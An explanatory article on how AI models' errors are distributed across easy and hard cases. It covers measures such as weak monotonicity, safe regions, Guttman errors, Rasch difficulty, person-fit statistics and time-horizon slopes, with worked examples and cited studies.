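# Do AI models fail only on the hardest cases? Error patterns by difficulty and trust in accurate models

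## What does it mean for a model to fail only on the hardest cases?

An AI model's error pattern is how its mistakes are distributed across easy and hard cases. Two models with the same accuracy, or share of cases they get right, can have very different error patterns. One may fail only on cases that would trouble an expert, while the other also occasionally fails on cases that almost anyone would get right. This difference matters to people deciding when to rely on a model's answer and when to check it.

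An item, or case, is a single question, image, patient or task that an evaluator can mark a model right or wrong on. The error rate is the share of items the model gets wrong. A difficulty level is one of several groups of items ranked from easiest to hardest by a stated measure. That measure might be the number of carries for sums, or the share of students who answer incorrectly for exam questions. The choice of measure can change whether a model appears to fail only on the hardest items.

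Suppose three models take a test of 1,000 cases, with 200 at each of five difficulty levels. Each makes 50 errors and scores 95%.

| Errors at each level | 1 (easiest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Model C | 18 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 50 |

Model A makes 45 of its 50 errors at the hardest level and none at the three easiest. Model B gets one case in twenty wrong at every level. Model C does worst on the easiest cases.

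The 95% figure is realistic. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes how benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) tend to fall out of use once models reach 90–95% on them, because developers blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and answer keys. The developers were largely right. When the researchers rechecked fifteen such benchmarks, faults in the test accounted for more than half of the apparent failures on most of them. But genuine errors remained, some on very simple items. Most of the models in the study, which were current in January 2025, misread a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink", taking "it" to mean the pen. This is an easy-case error, meaning an error on an item that competent people nearly always get right.

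### Why people expect model A

Someone who learns only that a model scores 95% will probably picture something like model A, because that is what their experience with other people suggests. A student who can solve differential equations can nearly always add fractions, and if one couldn't, the teacher would suspect a slip or a copied answer. Mitchell (2026) argues in *Jagged Intelligence* that a person's ability at one kind of task can often predict their ability at similar tasks, but that this doesn't hold for current AI systems.

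*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) uses addition to show how the expectation misleads users. Early language models failed at sums as small as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people reason to start trusting them with arithmetic. A wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" then seriously damaged that trust, because users had assumed the model could easily do such a sum.

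The same assumption carries higher stakes in medicine. *Trustworthy AI*, a paper on the ethics of AI with a focus on medical uses, compares an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 judgments with an AI system that is right in 990. The paper argues that these counts don't settle which to believe when the two disagree, because they leave out what the errors are like. The omission does little harm with a human expert, since other people make similar errors and can infer what the expert's are like, but they can't do this with a machine. The paper deals mainly with how far off an error is (one example is a person who labels a photograph of a cube as a hippopotamus), but the argument seems to apply to which cases a model gets wrong as well. A system that is right in 990 of 1,000 cases could still be wrong on the ten easiest.

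### Weak monotonicity

A model satisfies weak monotonicity if its error rate at each difficulty level is at least as high as at every easier level. With e₁ for the error rate at the easiest level and e₅ for the rate at the hardest, the condition for a five-level test is:

e₁ ≤ e₂ ≤ e₃ ≤ e₄ ≤ e₅

"Weak" refers to the ≤ sign, which allows levels to tie. The name is a working label. No one is known to have coined it in this sense, and machine learning researchers already use it for something else.

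With only 200 cases per level, some differences between levels could be chance, but for now we can treat the counts in the table as giving the models' true error rates. Model A passes, with rates of 0%, 0%, 0%, 2.5% and 22.5%. Model B also passes, with 5% at every level. Model C, with rates of 9%, 3%, 2%, 4% and 7%, does not pass, because level 1 has a higher error rate than each of the four harder levels and level 2 has a higher rate than level 3. A reversal is a pair of levels in which the harder level has a lower observed error rate than the easier one. Model C has five reversals among the ten pairs.

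Reversals also occur in real results. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about video when visibility is poor, has three levels based on how much reasoning its designers intended each question to require. On the real-world questions, 23 of 24 configurations of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) lost accuracy with each step up in level. The exception was Kimi K3, which scored 86.7% at level 1 and 88.8% at level 2. Reversals were much more common in real fog, where 11 of the 24 configurations did better at level 3 than at level 2. The designers caution that these comparisons alone cannot explain a reversal, which might come from the model, the mix of questions or the difficulty of annotating them.

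Weak monotonicity is necessary but not sufficient for saying that a model fails only on the hardest cases. It is necessary because any reversal means that the model has more trouble with some easier group of cases than with some harder one. But Model B satisfies it while getting ten of the 200 easiest cases and ten of the 200 hardest wrong, and nobody would describe that as failing only on the hardest cases.

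Requiring errors to increase from each level to the next (< instead of ≤) would not help. It would exclude model A, which makes no errors on the first three levels, and admit a model with 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 errors, which still gets 3% of the easiest cases wrong. Model B lacks a low error rate on the easiest cases, and a condition that only compares levels with each other does not guarantee one.

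*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, reports something like B's flat profile, but only over part of the difficulty range. In a separate step, each model rated the difficulty of every task from 1 to 10 without solving it. In the control condition, the models' accuracy was 0.381 on the quarter of tasks they rated hardest. Among the rest, the ratings were barely related to accuracy. Because the difficulty ratings are the models' own estimates, we can't tell from this result whether a person would have found those tasks easy.

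### A safe region

A safe region is a range of difficulty, starting with the easiest cases, in which the model makes no errors or errs at less than some tiny rate that the evaluator has stated. Model A has a safe region covering levels 1 to 3, with 600 cases and no errors. Model B has none unless the evaluator accepts an error rate of 5%. Model C has none either, because its lowest error rate, 2%, is at a middle level of difficulty, and it errs more often on easier cases.

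Vendrow and colleagues define a closely related idea, the "reliability frontier", as the most advanced tasks that a model can perform consistently without error. They contrast it with the "capabilities frontier", the most advanced tasks that the model can perform at all. Model A's reliability frontier is at level 3 and its capabilities frontier is somewhere in level 5. Model B has no reliability frontier on this test, even though it solves 95% of the hardest cases. The reliability frontier differs slightly from a safe region, because they estimate it by finding the hardest benchmark on which a model scores 100%, and a model could in principle do that and still get a question wrong on an easier benchmark.

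Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, describes a different variant, a "safe operating area" in which users receive either a correct response or an "I don't know", so a refusal counts as safe. If model B had declined to answer the ten cases it got wrong at level 1, it would have had a safe operating area there without solving any more cases. That would be an improvement for a user who mainly fears acting on a wrong answer.

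Neither a safe region nor weak monotonicity guarantees the other. For example, a model with 0, 0, 20, 5 and 25 errors, from the easiest level to the hardest, has a safe region of two levels but makes fewer errors at the fourth level than at the third. Model A has both properties, which together come close to what people usually mean when they say that a model fails only on the hardest cases.

### The Guttman pattern

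Weak monotonicity and safe regions concern groups of cases, while the Guttman pattern, named after the social scientist Louis Guttman and his method of scaling, concerns single items. A model fits this pattern if, whenever it solves an item, it also solves every easier item. Its record then has one difficulty cut-off, with only correct answers below it and only wrong answers above.

Model A fails this test. It misses five cases at level 4 but solves 155 harder cases at level 5, which makes 775 pairs in which it misses the easier case and solves the harder one. B has 19,000 such pairs and C has 20,268, which are similar counts even though only B satisfies weak monotonicity. A model with 50 errors would fit the Guttman pattern only if it missed exactly the 50 hardest cases. Perfect Guttman patterns are rare in data from people too, and it would be unreasonable to withhold trust from a model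 for lacking one.

A more forgiving approach is to measure how close a model comes to a clean cut-off. Zhou and colleagues do this with a score called difficulty concordance, which is based on the model's success curve, a plot of its probability of success against difficulty. A model that is good at everything up to some difficulty and bad at everything beyond it has perfect concordance. If success declines smoothly along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the underlying measure equals the curve's steepest slope. The researchers point out that concordance differs from correlation. For example, the error rate of the model with 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 errors correlates perfectly with difficulty, but its accuracy only falls from 97% to 93%, so a user gets very little warning of where it will fail.

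### Other meanings of "monotonicity", and some neighbouring ideas

In much of machine learning, monotonicity is a relation between a model's inputs and its output. For example, a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) call a model "weakly monotone" in a feature if raising that feature, with all others unchanged, never lowers the prediction. They give the example of a small loan model that predicts a high loan for a childless applicant with an income of $30,000 and a current contract of length 9, but only a medium loan if the length is 10. The model violates monotonicity in contract length even though it predicts every case in its training data correctly, whereas a violation of monotonicity in difficulty consists of errors.

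Researchers also speak of accuracy that rises steadily with model size, but this compares different models, while weak monotonicity compares difficulty levels within one model. Larger models can score better overall and still make errors on easy cases, as Zhou and colleagues found in the model families they studied.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Any of the three example models could be well calibrated. Model C would be if it stated 91% confidence on the easiest cases, 97% at level 2, 98% at level 3, 96% at level 4 and 93% on the hardest.

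Jaggedness, a popular word for the unevenness of AI abilities, usually refers to differences between whole tasks. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it against human performance. They calculate how many standard deviations the model's score is above or below the human average on each task, then measure how widely these values spread across tasks. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives a jaggedness index of 1.50. A model that was equally far above the human average on every task would have an index of zero, but it could still make errors on both easy and hard items within each task, as model B does.

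Logic fixes the order of difficulty between two questions when a correct answer to the harder one entails a correct answer to the easier one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines "entailment monotonicity" for such pairs. The paper's test uses two-step questions, each paired with a version that supplies the answer to the first step. A model's confidence should be at least as high on the shorter version, because whenever it gets both steps right, it also gets the second step right. Ordinary difficulty levels have no such guarantee. A model can unscramble a ten-letter anagram and miss a three-letter one without contradiction, so only testing can establish whether its errors follow the levels.

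## Difficult for whom?

Whether a model has failed on an easy case depends on how difficulty is ranked, and two reasonable rankings can classify the same error in opposite ways. ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, includes one about a rolling ball that is pushed in the direction it is already moving. The correct answer is that the ball speeds up. ARC labels this a third-grade question, yet *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) lists three large language models that got it wrong. Judged by school grade, these look like errors on an easy case. But the paper also ranks the questions by how thousands of language models did on them, and the ball question falls among the hardest tenth, which makes the same errors failures on a hard case.

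### Ways to rank items

The most direct measure of human difficulty is the share of people who get an item wrong. This requires many people to answer every item, and the result depends on who they are. Most of the general public would miss a pharmacology question that 20% of final-year medical students miss.

Expert ratings of difficulty are easier to collect. Exam designers often give more points for questions they expect to be harder, and each problem in the mathematics benchmark MATH has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. These scales are coarse, and experts can misjudge what other people will struggle with.

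Researchers can also count the reasoning steps in a worked solution. This needs no test-takers, but it treats every step as equally hard. For longer tasks, such as programming projects, they can measure how long a skilled person needs, but time partly reflects tedium. Retyping 500 dates in a new format takes longer than solving many logic puzzles, but few people would call it harder.

Model difficulty ignores people altogether and uses the failures of many AI models. The simplest version is the share of models that get an item wrong. A more elaborate version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for tests taken by people. It gives the probability that model j solves item i as:

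P(model j solves item i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j, βᵢ is the difficulty of item i, and e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718). Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when an item's difficulty equals its ability, an 88% chance when the item is two units easier, and a 12% chance when it is two units harder. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item. A program searches for the values that best fit the table.

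The Rasch model is most useful when different AI models have answered different items, since it won't rate an item as hard merely because only weak models attempted it. If every AI model has answered every item, the Rasch model puts the items in the same order as a count of failures.

Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues point out in *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty* that this order can be unstable if the population includes a system that fails easy items and solves some hard ones. They recommend item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model, because it can give more weight to systems whose results fit the general pattern. This weighting generally requires parameters beyond ability and difficulty, which can cause other problems. When Kordi and colleagues tried a four-parameter version, questions that no model could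 answer ended up near the middle of the difficulty scale, so they kept the plain Rasch model. More fundamentally, the weighting treats models that fail easy items as a source of noise, when they are what we want to detect.

### Why the measure has to be independent

If a model's own failures define difficulty, the model satisfies weak monotonicity by construction. Model C from the previous section made 18 errors at the easiest level and 14 at the hardest. If we re-rank its 1,000 cases by putting the 950 it solved before the 50 it missed, its record becomes a perfect Guttman pattern. The same re-ranking would also produce a perfect pattern for a model that guessed at random.

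Defining difficulty by a population of models creates the same problem for the average. If we rank items by the share of models that fail them, the average error rate at each level is the average of the shares we used for sorting, so it can't fall from one level to the next. A model whose results resemble the average will nearly satisfy the property too. An individual model can still violate it. If one model out of 20 misses item X and 15 miss item Y, the model that missed X may be among the five that solved Y. But this reversal is only evidence that the model differs from its peers. When most models make the same error on an easy case, as may have happened with the ball question, the item is ranked as hard and the error no longer counts as a violation.

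*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how much this circularity can inflate a result. Its benchmark consists of mathematics questions from the Korean college entrance exam. The researchers tried to predict the models' average accuracy on each question, partly from how much the models disagreed about it. Disagreement explained 79% of the variation in accuracy when the models answered directly and 77% when they reasoned at length first. However, if a share p of models solve a question, their disagreement is p(1 − p), so the predictor largely restates the accuracy it is meant to predict. When disagreement came from one mode and accuracy from the other, the explained share fell to between 47% and 60%.

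When difficulty is measured independently of the models, for example by the share of examinees who failed a question, a model's errors may or may not follow the difficulty ratings, so the result is a finding about the model. Kordi and colleagues ran a check that falls between the two cases, using two Qwen3 models whose answers had not contributed to the difficulty ratings. The models' accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of questions to the hardest. It could have done otherwise, so the result is evidence that language models tend to have trouble with the same questions, but it provides little evidence about whether people do too.

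### How well the measures agree

Expert ratings of difficulty can follow human performance closely. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) compared expert ratings on a ten-point scale with competitors' scores on 360 problems from the Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates. The correlation was 0.80, even though all the problems were at levels 7 to 9.

The same ratings had little or no relation to the accuracy of six language models. Like model B, these models did about equally well at all three levels, while people did worse as the level rose. A narrow range of difficulty usually weakens a correlation, but it can't fully explain this result, because the human scores covered the same range. The models were GPT-4o mini and five open-weight models, all far behind the current frontier, so newer models might show a different pattern.

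Park and colleagues compared how well expert judgment and human performance predict what models get wrong, using 339 questions from 2014 to 2025. For expert judgment, they used the points examiners assigned to each question. For human performance, they used error rates from EBSi, an arm of Korea's public educational broadcaster, which collects answers from a large share of the roughly half a million people who sit the exam each year. When models answered directly, examinees' error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy (R² = 0.27), and examiner points explained 15%. When the models reasoned first, the figures were 18% and 5%.

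Human error rates were therefore the better guide, but they left most of the variation unexplained. The comparison is a little unfair to the examiners, because every question in the set was worth either three or four points, and a two-value scale can't explain much. Examinees also saw 203 of the questions as multiple choice, while the models had to answer without options. EBSi doesn't publish error rates for the two-point questions, which are generally easier, so the study has less evidence about questions that nearly everyone gets right.

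The Korean data also show that models with similar scores can improve on questions of different difficulty. Park and colleagues measured the share of questions on which a model erred more often than examinees did, and how far that share fell when the model reasoned before answering. For GPT-5.1, it fell by 18 percentage points more on the hardest questions (those that at least 76% of examinees missed) than on the easiest (those that at most half missed). For GPT-5, it fell by 4 points less on the hardest questions than on the easiest. The two models' best scores were similar, at 93.2% and 94.1%. These figures measure improvement, so they don't show on their own whether a model still makes more errors on easy questions than on hard ones.

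Kordi and colleagues compared human-based measures with model difficulty on a much larger scale. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated model difficulty by fitting the Rasch model to results from 4,354 to 5,870 language models on a public leaderboard. They then calculated its rank correlations with the human-based measures, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The strongest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But the correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. Most of the other correlations were weak.

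These results show that grade levels, expert ratings, step counts and lengths, the usual stand-ins for human difficulty, are poor guides to model difficulty. Human difficulty itself could still be a good guide, because none of these stand-ins measures how people actually did. The MATH figures also come only from problems at the benchmark's highest level, which vary less in difficulty than the full set.

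In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used difficulty ratings from tests on real students. They fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models on four exams and compared the results with the student ratings. In the table, "hard" means the hardest third of items for students and "easy" the easiest third.

| Exam | Items | Rank correlation, model and student difficulty | Hard items that over 90% of models solved | Easy items that most models failed |
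|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The low correlation on the medical exam is partly a ceiling effect. At least 90% of the models solved about three quarters of its items, so there were few failures from which to build a ranking. The last column counts only items that most of the models failed. If each model missed a different 5% of the easy items, scattered at random, most models would get hardly any of the same items wrong, and the column would still show roughly zero. The table therefore suggests that shared failures on easy items are rare on these exams, but it doesn't show how often any one model misses easy items.

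Li and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace human difficulty ratings. They showed each model the question and the correct answer, and asked how difficult students would find it. The average rank correlation with the student data was 0.28, and only 0.13 on the medical exam. Models that did better on the exams didn't always give better estimates. GPT-5 solved more items than GPT-4.1, but its correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4.1. The ratings were also poor at predicting the models' own errors. When comparing an item it had missed with one it had solved, a model rated the missed item as more difficult only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. This is a reason for caution about results based on models' own difficulty ratings, such as those from the graduate economics exam in the previous section.

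### The "different, not worse" objection

Kordi and colleagues conclude that human measures of difficulty are not well suited to studying language models. One could go further and object to the idea of easy-case errors. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers is hard for a person but easy for a calculator, and we don't think less of the calculator because it can't recognize a face. The order of difficulty may also be different for a language model than for us, so a model that misses the ball question but solves questions people find much harder may be failing only on cases that are hard for it.

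After seeing a model's results, anyone can rank the cases so that the errors come last. There is therefore always some ranking on which the model fails only on the hardest cases. This objection is circular unless its ranking also predicts failures on new items or in new runs.

There is some evidence that such rankings exist. In the Qwen3 check, ratings built from other models' answers predicted where two new models would do worse. Some failures also recur reliably. Park and colleagues tested the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on a Korean exam question that 62% of examinees got right. The model gave the correct answer when told to answer directly, but was wrong in all five runs when it worked through the problem at length. This is hard to dismiss as a random slip, although a single question can't establish an orderly ranking.

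The usual reply is that people deploy and supervise models according to how hard tasks are for humans. Someone who receives an answer to a new question can't look up how thousands of models did on it, but can often tell whether a competent colleague would find it easy. If they check only the answers to questions that look hard, they will miss errors on the ones that look easy, whatever caused those errors. Park and colleagues make a similar point when they call a model that solves olympiad problems but makes mistakes on textbook ones "arguably less trustworthy". They also say that their benchmark can't show which model reasons better, because it records only outcomes.

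I think both sides are right about something, and they are answering different questions.

 

Where a ranking predicts new failures, the objection is right that errors on easy cases need not mean a model is careless or generally weak. Those errors are still just as harmful to someone who wasn't looking for them. The reply is right about that harm, but only to the extent that people decide what to check by how hard it is for humans and have no better guide. A reliable forecast of which new items a model will miss would remove much of the problem.

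### When difficulty has several dimensions

So far, every measure has placed items on a single line from easy to hard. But an item can be hard in several ways, and Kordi and colleagues found that human-based measures don't consistently agree even with one another. Suppose a model has these error rates on three kinds of addition:

| Kind of sum | Digits in each number | Carries | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
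| P | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| Q | 6 | 0 | 2% |
| R | 6 | 5 | 4% |

We can rank the sums by digits or by carries, and the sums themselves don't determine which ranking is right. The model's higher error rate on P is a reversal if we rank by digits, because P is then easier than Q, but it is what we would expect if we rank by carries, which makes P harder.

One way around this is to call one item harder than another only if it is at least as hard on every dimension and harder on at least one. R is then harder than both P and Q, but P and Q are not ranked against each other. This kind of ranking is called a partial order, and weak monotonicity can apply only to the pairs it ranks. The model satisfies weak monotonicity on Q and R, where its error rates are 2% and 4%, but violates it on P and R, where they are 6% and 4%.

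An evaluator who also wants to rank P against Q has to decide how many extra digits add as much difficulty as one carry, and that choice can create or remove a reversal. Using the Rasch model involves a similar but implicit choice, because it gives each item a single difficulty even if P is harder for some models and Q for others.

The reversal between P and R is more robust because it remains under any weighting that counts both digits and carries as adding difficulty. However, each added dimension leaves fewer pairs that can be compared. If the dimensions are unrelated, the chance that two randomly chosen items can be ranked is one in two with two dimensions and one in 16 with five. A model could then pass mainly because the test compared so few easy cases with hard ones.

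## How is a violation measured, and when is it only noise?

Once the items are ranked, an evaluator can check a model's record for errors that are out of order. Suppose that four models each solve four of six exam questions, ranked by how many students missed them:

| Model | 1 (easiest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (hardest) | Guttman errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 0 |
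| E | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 2 |
| F | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 5 |
| G | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 8 |

### Guttman errors

A Guttman error is a pair of questions in which the model misses the easier one and solves the harder one. Model E has two, because it misses question 3 but solves questions 4 and 5. The most errors a model can have is the number of questions it solves times the number it misses. Model G reaches its maximum of 4 × 2 = 8, because the two questions it misses are the two easiest.

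The number of violations grows with the length of the test, so a share is easier to interpret. The share is based on every pair of cases from different difficulty levels in which a model solved one case and missed the other. In the 1,000-case test from the first section, the missed case was the easier one in 2% of these pairs for model A, 50% for model B and 53% for model C. Random errors would give about 50%. The benchmark ConsisEval uses a related score, the chance that a model solves an easy question given that it solved a harder counterpart.

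Counting Guttman errors gives every error the same weight. Missing question 3 and solving question 4 counts as much as missing question 1 and solving question 6, even if questions 3 and 4 are almost equally hard.

### Loevinger's H and Mokken scaling

Loevinger's H, named after the psychologist Jane Loevinger, compares the number of Guttman errors in a whole population with the number we would expect if the items were unrelated. Suppose 100 models answer one easy and one hard question:

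| | Solve the hard question | Miss the hard question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the easy question | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Miss the easy question | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

If the questions were unrelated, 20% of the 40 models that solved the hard question would miss the easy one, giving 8 Guttman errors. There are only 4, so H = 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. For a longer test, we total the observed errors and the expected errors separately over all pairs of questions before dividing. An H of 1 means there are no Guttman errors, and an H of 0 means there are as many as unrelated questions would produce.

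H is the main statistic in Mokken scaling, which the political scientist Rob Mokken proposed in 1971 as a probabilistic version of Guttman scaling. On the Guttman scale of arithmetic skills in *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (2015), everyone who can divide can also count. Mokken scaling requires only that people who can divide are more likely to be able to count.

The basic version of Mokken scaling assumes that a more able respondent is at least as likely to solve any given item. This compares respondents, not difficulty levels. The stricter double monotonicity model also assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every respondent. If that order matched the ranking we are using, every AI model would satisfy weak monotonicity.

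A value of H can't settle whether it does. If 100 equally able models each have an 80% chance of solving the easy question and, independently, a 40% chance of solving the hard one, about 8 will miss the easy question and solve the hard one. H will then be about 0, even though every model is twice as likely to solve the easy question. H also depends on how much the models differ in ability, which makes it a poor test of any one model. Mokken scaling also normally ranks items by the respondents' own results, which brings back the circularity discussed in the previous section.

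### Person-fit statistics

A person-fit statistic measures how unusual one respondent's record is. According to *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), researchers use such statistics to detect exam fraud and careless survey answers, among other things. One of the most popular, l_z, is based on how probable the record is for someone of the respondent's ability.

For example, suppose the Rasch model gives an AI model that solves four of the six questions success probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 25%. The probability of D's exact record is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.75, or 15.4%. The last two factors are the chances of missing questions 5 and 6. If l is the natural logarithm of this probability, then:

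l_z = (l − expected value of l) / (standard deviation of l)

With these six probabilities, the expected value is −2.95 and the standard deviation is 1.19.

| Model | Probability of the record | l | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15.4% | −1.87 | 0.9 |
| E | 3.8% | −3.26 | −0.3 |
| F | 0.27% | −5.91 | −2.5 |
| G | 0.03% | −8.11 | −4.3 |

A common cut-off of −1.96 would flag F and G but not E. This cut-off assumes that l_z follows a standard normal distribution. *Simplicity Above Elegance* builds on a 2001 result by Snijders, who showed that l_z doesn't follow that distribution when ability is estimated, as it is in practice. With only six questions, the normal distribution would be a rough approximation even if ability were known.

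*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar statistic, with the same cut-off, to 71 language models' answers to medical exam questions. Weak models were flagged as having unusual records more often, but some highly accurate models were flagged too, which their accuracy alone would not have revealed. Because the question difficulties came from the language models' answers, a flag means only that a model's record is unusual among language models.

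A record can also be flagged without containing a reversal. The Rasch model predicts that success declines with difficulty, so a flat error rate can look unusual in a long enough record even though it satisfies weak monotonicity.

### The slope of the success curve

The slope of the success curve shows how much warning difficulty gives of failure. The best-known example for AI comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a software task an AI system can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits this logistic curve to each system's results:

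P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and β sets the slope. The difficulty ranking is based on human working time, so it doesn't depend on the systems' own failures.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the slope:

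β = ln(0.8/0.2) / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. We can also solve for the task length at other success rates:

| Success rate | Task length for a skilled person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 7 min | extrapolation |
| 95% | about 2 min | extrapolation |
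| 99% | about 7 seconds | extrapolation |
| 99.9% | about 0.1 seconds | extrapolation |

The seven-second figure shows how shallow the fitted slope is. It is not a measurement, and it doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4.5 fails one in a hundred tasks of that length. If the 80% horizon had been about 2 hours 25 minutes, half the 50% horizon, the same formula would give 99% success on 29-minute tasks.

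The extrapolation also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) considers the hypothesis that, for mathematics problems, success decays exponentially with task length. An exponential curve through the same 50% point would reach 99% success at a task length of about four minutes. But it would also put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, which fits METR's other estimate badly.

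A fit of this kind can't detect a reversal, because it assumes there are none. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) state that the chance of success must fall as the time a task takes humans rises, or a time horizon would not be well defined. They reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks with a more flexible curve, and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. METR's logistic curve has to slope steadily through this range. But the flexible curve can't reverse direction either, so if longer tasks were slightly easier somewhere in the range, it would also show that stretch as flat.

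They also found that, on 11 of 12 measures, a logistic fit with one slope for all systems predicted held-out results better than a fit with a separate slope for each. Some of the apparent differences in slope between systems may therefore be noise.

### The generality metric

Some success curves zigzag too much to have a meaningful slope. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, give the example of a program for completing letter series. They propose a measure that works for a curve of any shape and rewards solving everything up to a given difficulty. If ψ(h) is the share of items solved at difficulty h, the measure takes three steps:

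- Capability, Ψ, is the area under the success curve.
- Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M is the area under the curve of h × ψ(h). M is larger when more of the successes are on hard items.
- Generality is 1/S.

If each of the six questions at the start of this section takes up one unit of difficulty, all four models have a capability of 4. M is the sum of the midpoints of the solved questions. For model D, M is 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 3.5 = 8, so its spread is √(16 − 16) = 0 and its generality is infinite. The spreads of E, F and G are 2, 3.2 and 4. With evenly spaced single questions like these, the square of the spread is always twice the number of Guttman errors. This relationship doesn't hold when the spacing is uneven, because spread also depends on how far apart the questions are.

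A normalised version runs from −1 to +1. A model that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it scores +1, a model with a flat success curve scores 0, and a model that solves only the hardest items scores −1. Model B therefore scores 0 even though it satisfies weak monotonicity. The model from the first section with 0, 0, 20, 5 and 25 errors scores above 0 despite its reversal, because it makes no errors on the two easiest levels. The metric is thus closer to a test for a safe region than for weak monotonicity.

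Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used it to compare 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but less generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series based on such progressions but missed series that followed other simple patterns. On a different benchmark, though, simple learning agents were more general than people of similar capability.

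People can also have trouble with easy items. In a test of 496 people on 23 mazes, 13% had a normalised generality below 0, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. Some of them may have used strategies that suited only certain mazes. Others may just have been unlucky, since there were so few mazes.

### Reversals that arise by chance

Suppose a model has the same true error rate at all five difficulty levels, which satisfies weak monotonicity. Its observed rates will still differ by chance, and if we ignore ties, all 120 possible orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) are equally likely. Only one of these orders rises at every step from the easiest level to the hardest, so the model could show at least one reversal in 119 out of 120 tests.

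Ties make it slightly more likely that a test will show no reversals. With 200 cases per level and a true error rate of 5% at every level, the chance of seeing no reversal is about one in 50. A test with only three levels has the opposite weakness. A model with a flat error rate will produce the perfect order about once in six times even without ties, so seeing errors rise across three levels is weak evidence that they really rise with difficulty.

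Luo and colleagues classify a model as insensitive to difficulty if its accuracy rises from one difficulty level to the next harder one. The rises they list include 9.6 percentage points for OpenAI's Codex Mini, but also 0.5 and even 0.0 points for other models. The smallest could easily be noise. Kimi K3's 2.1-point reversal in GRAPE-Bench would also be hard to distinguish from luck in a small test. If the questions were independent, a gap of that size would need about 1,900 questions per level to reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

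Testing each pair of levels separately also raises the chance of a false alarm, since five levels give ten pairs. An order-restricted test avoids this by testing the whole pattern at once. It finds the best-fitting error rates that never fall as difficulty rises, and measures how much worse they fit the data than the observed rates do.

We can find the best fit with the pool adjacent violators algorithm. Whenever a level has a higher error rate than the next harder one, the algorithm replaces both rates with their average, and it keeps merging levels until no reversals remain. Model C made 18, 6, 4, 8 and 14 errors, from the easiest level to the hardest. The algorithm merges the first four levels at 9 errors each and leaves the fifth at 14.

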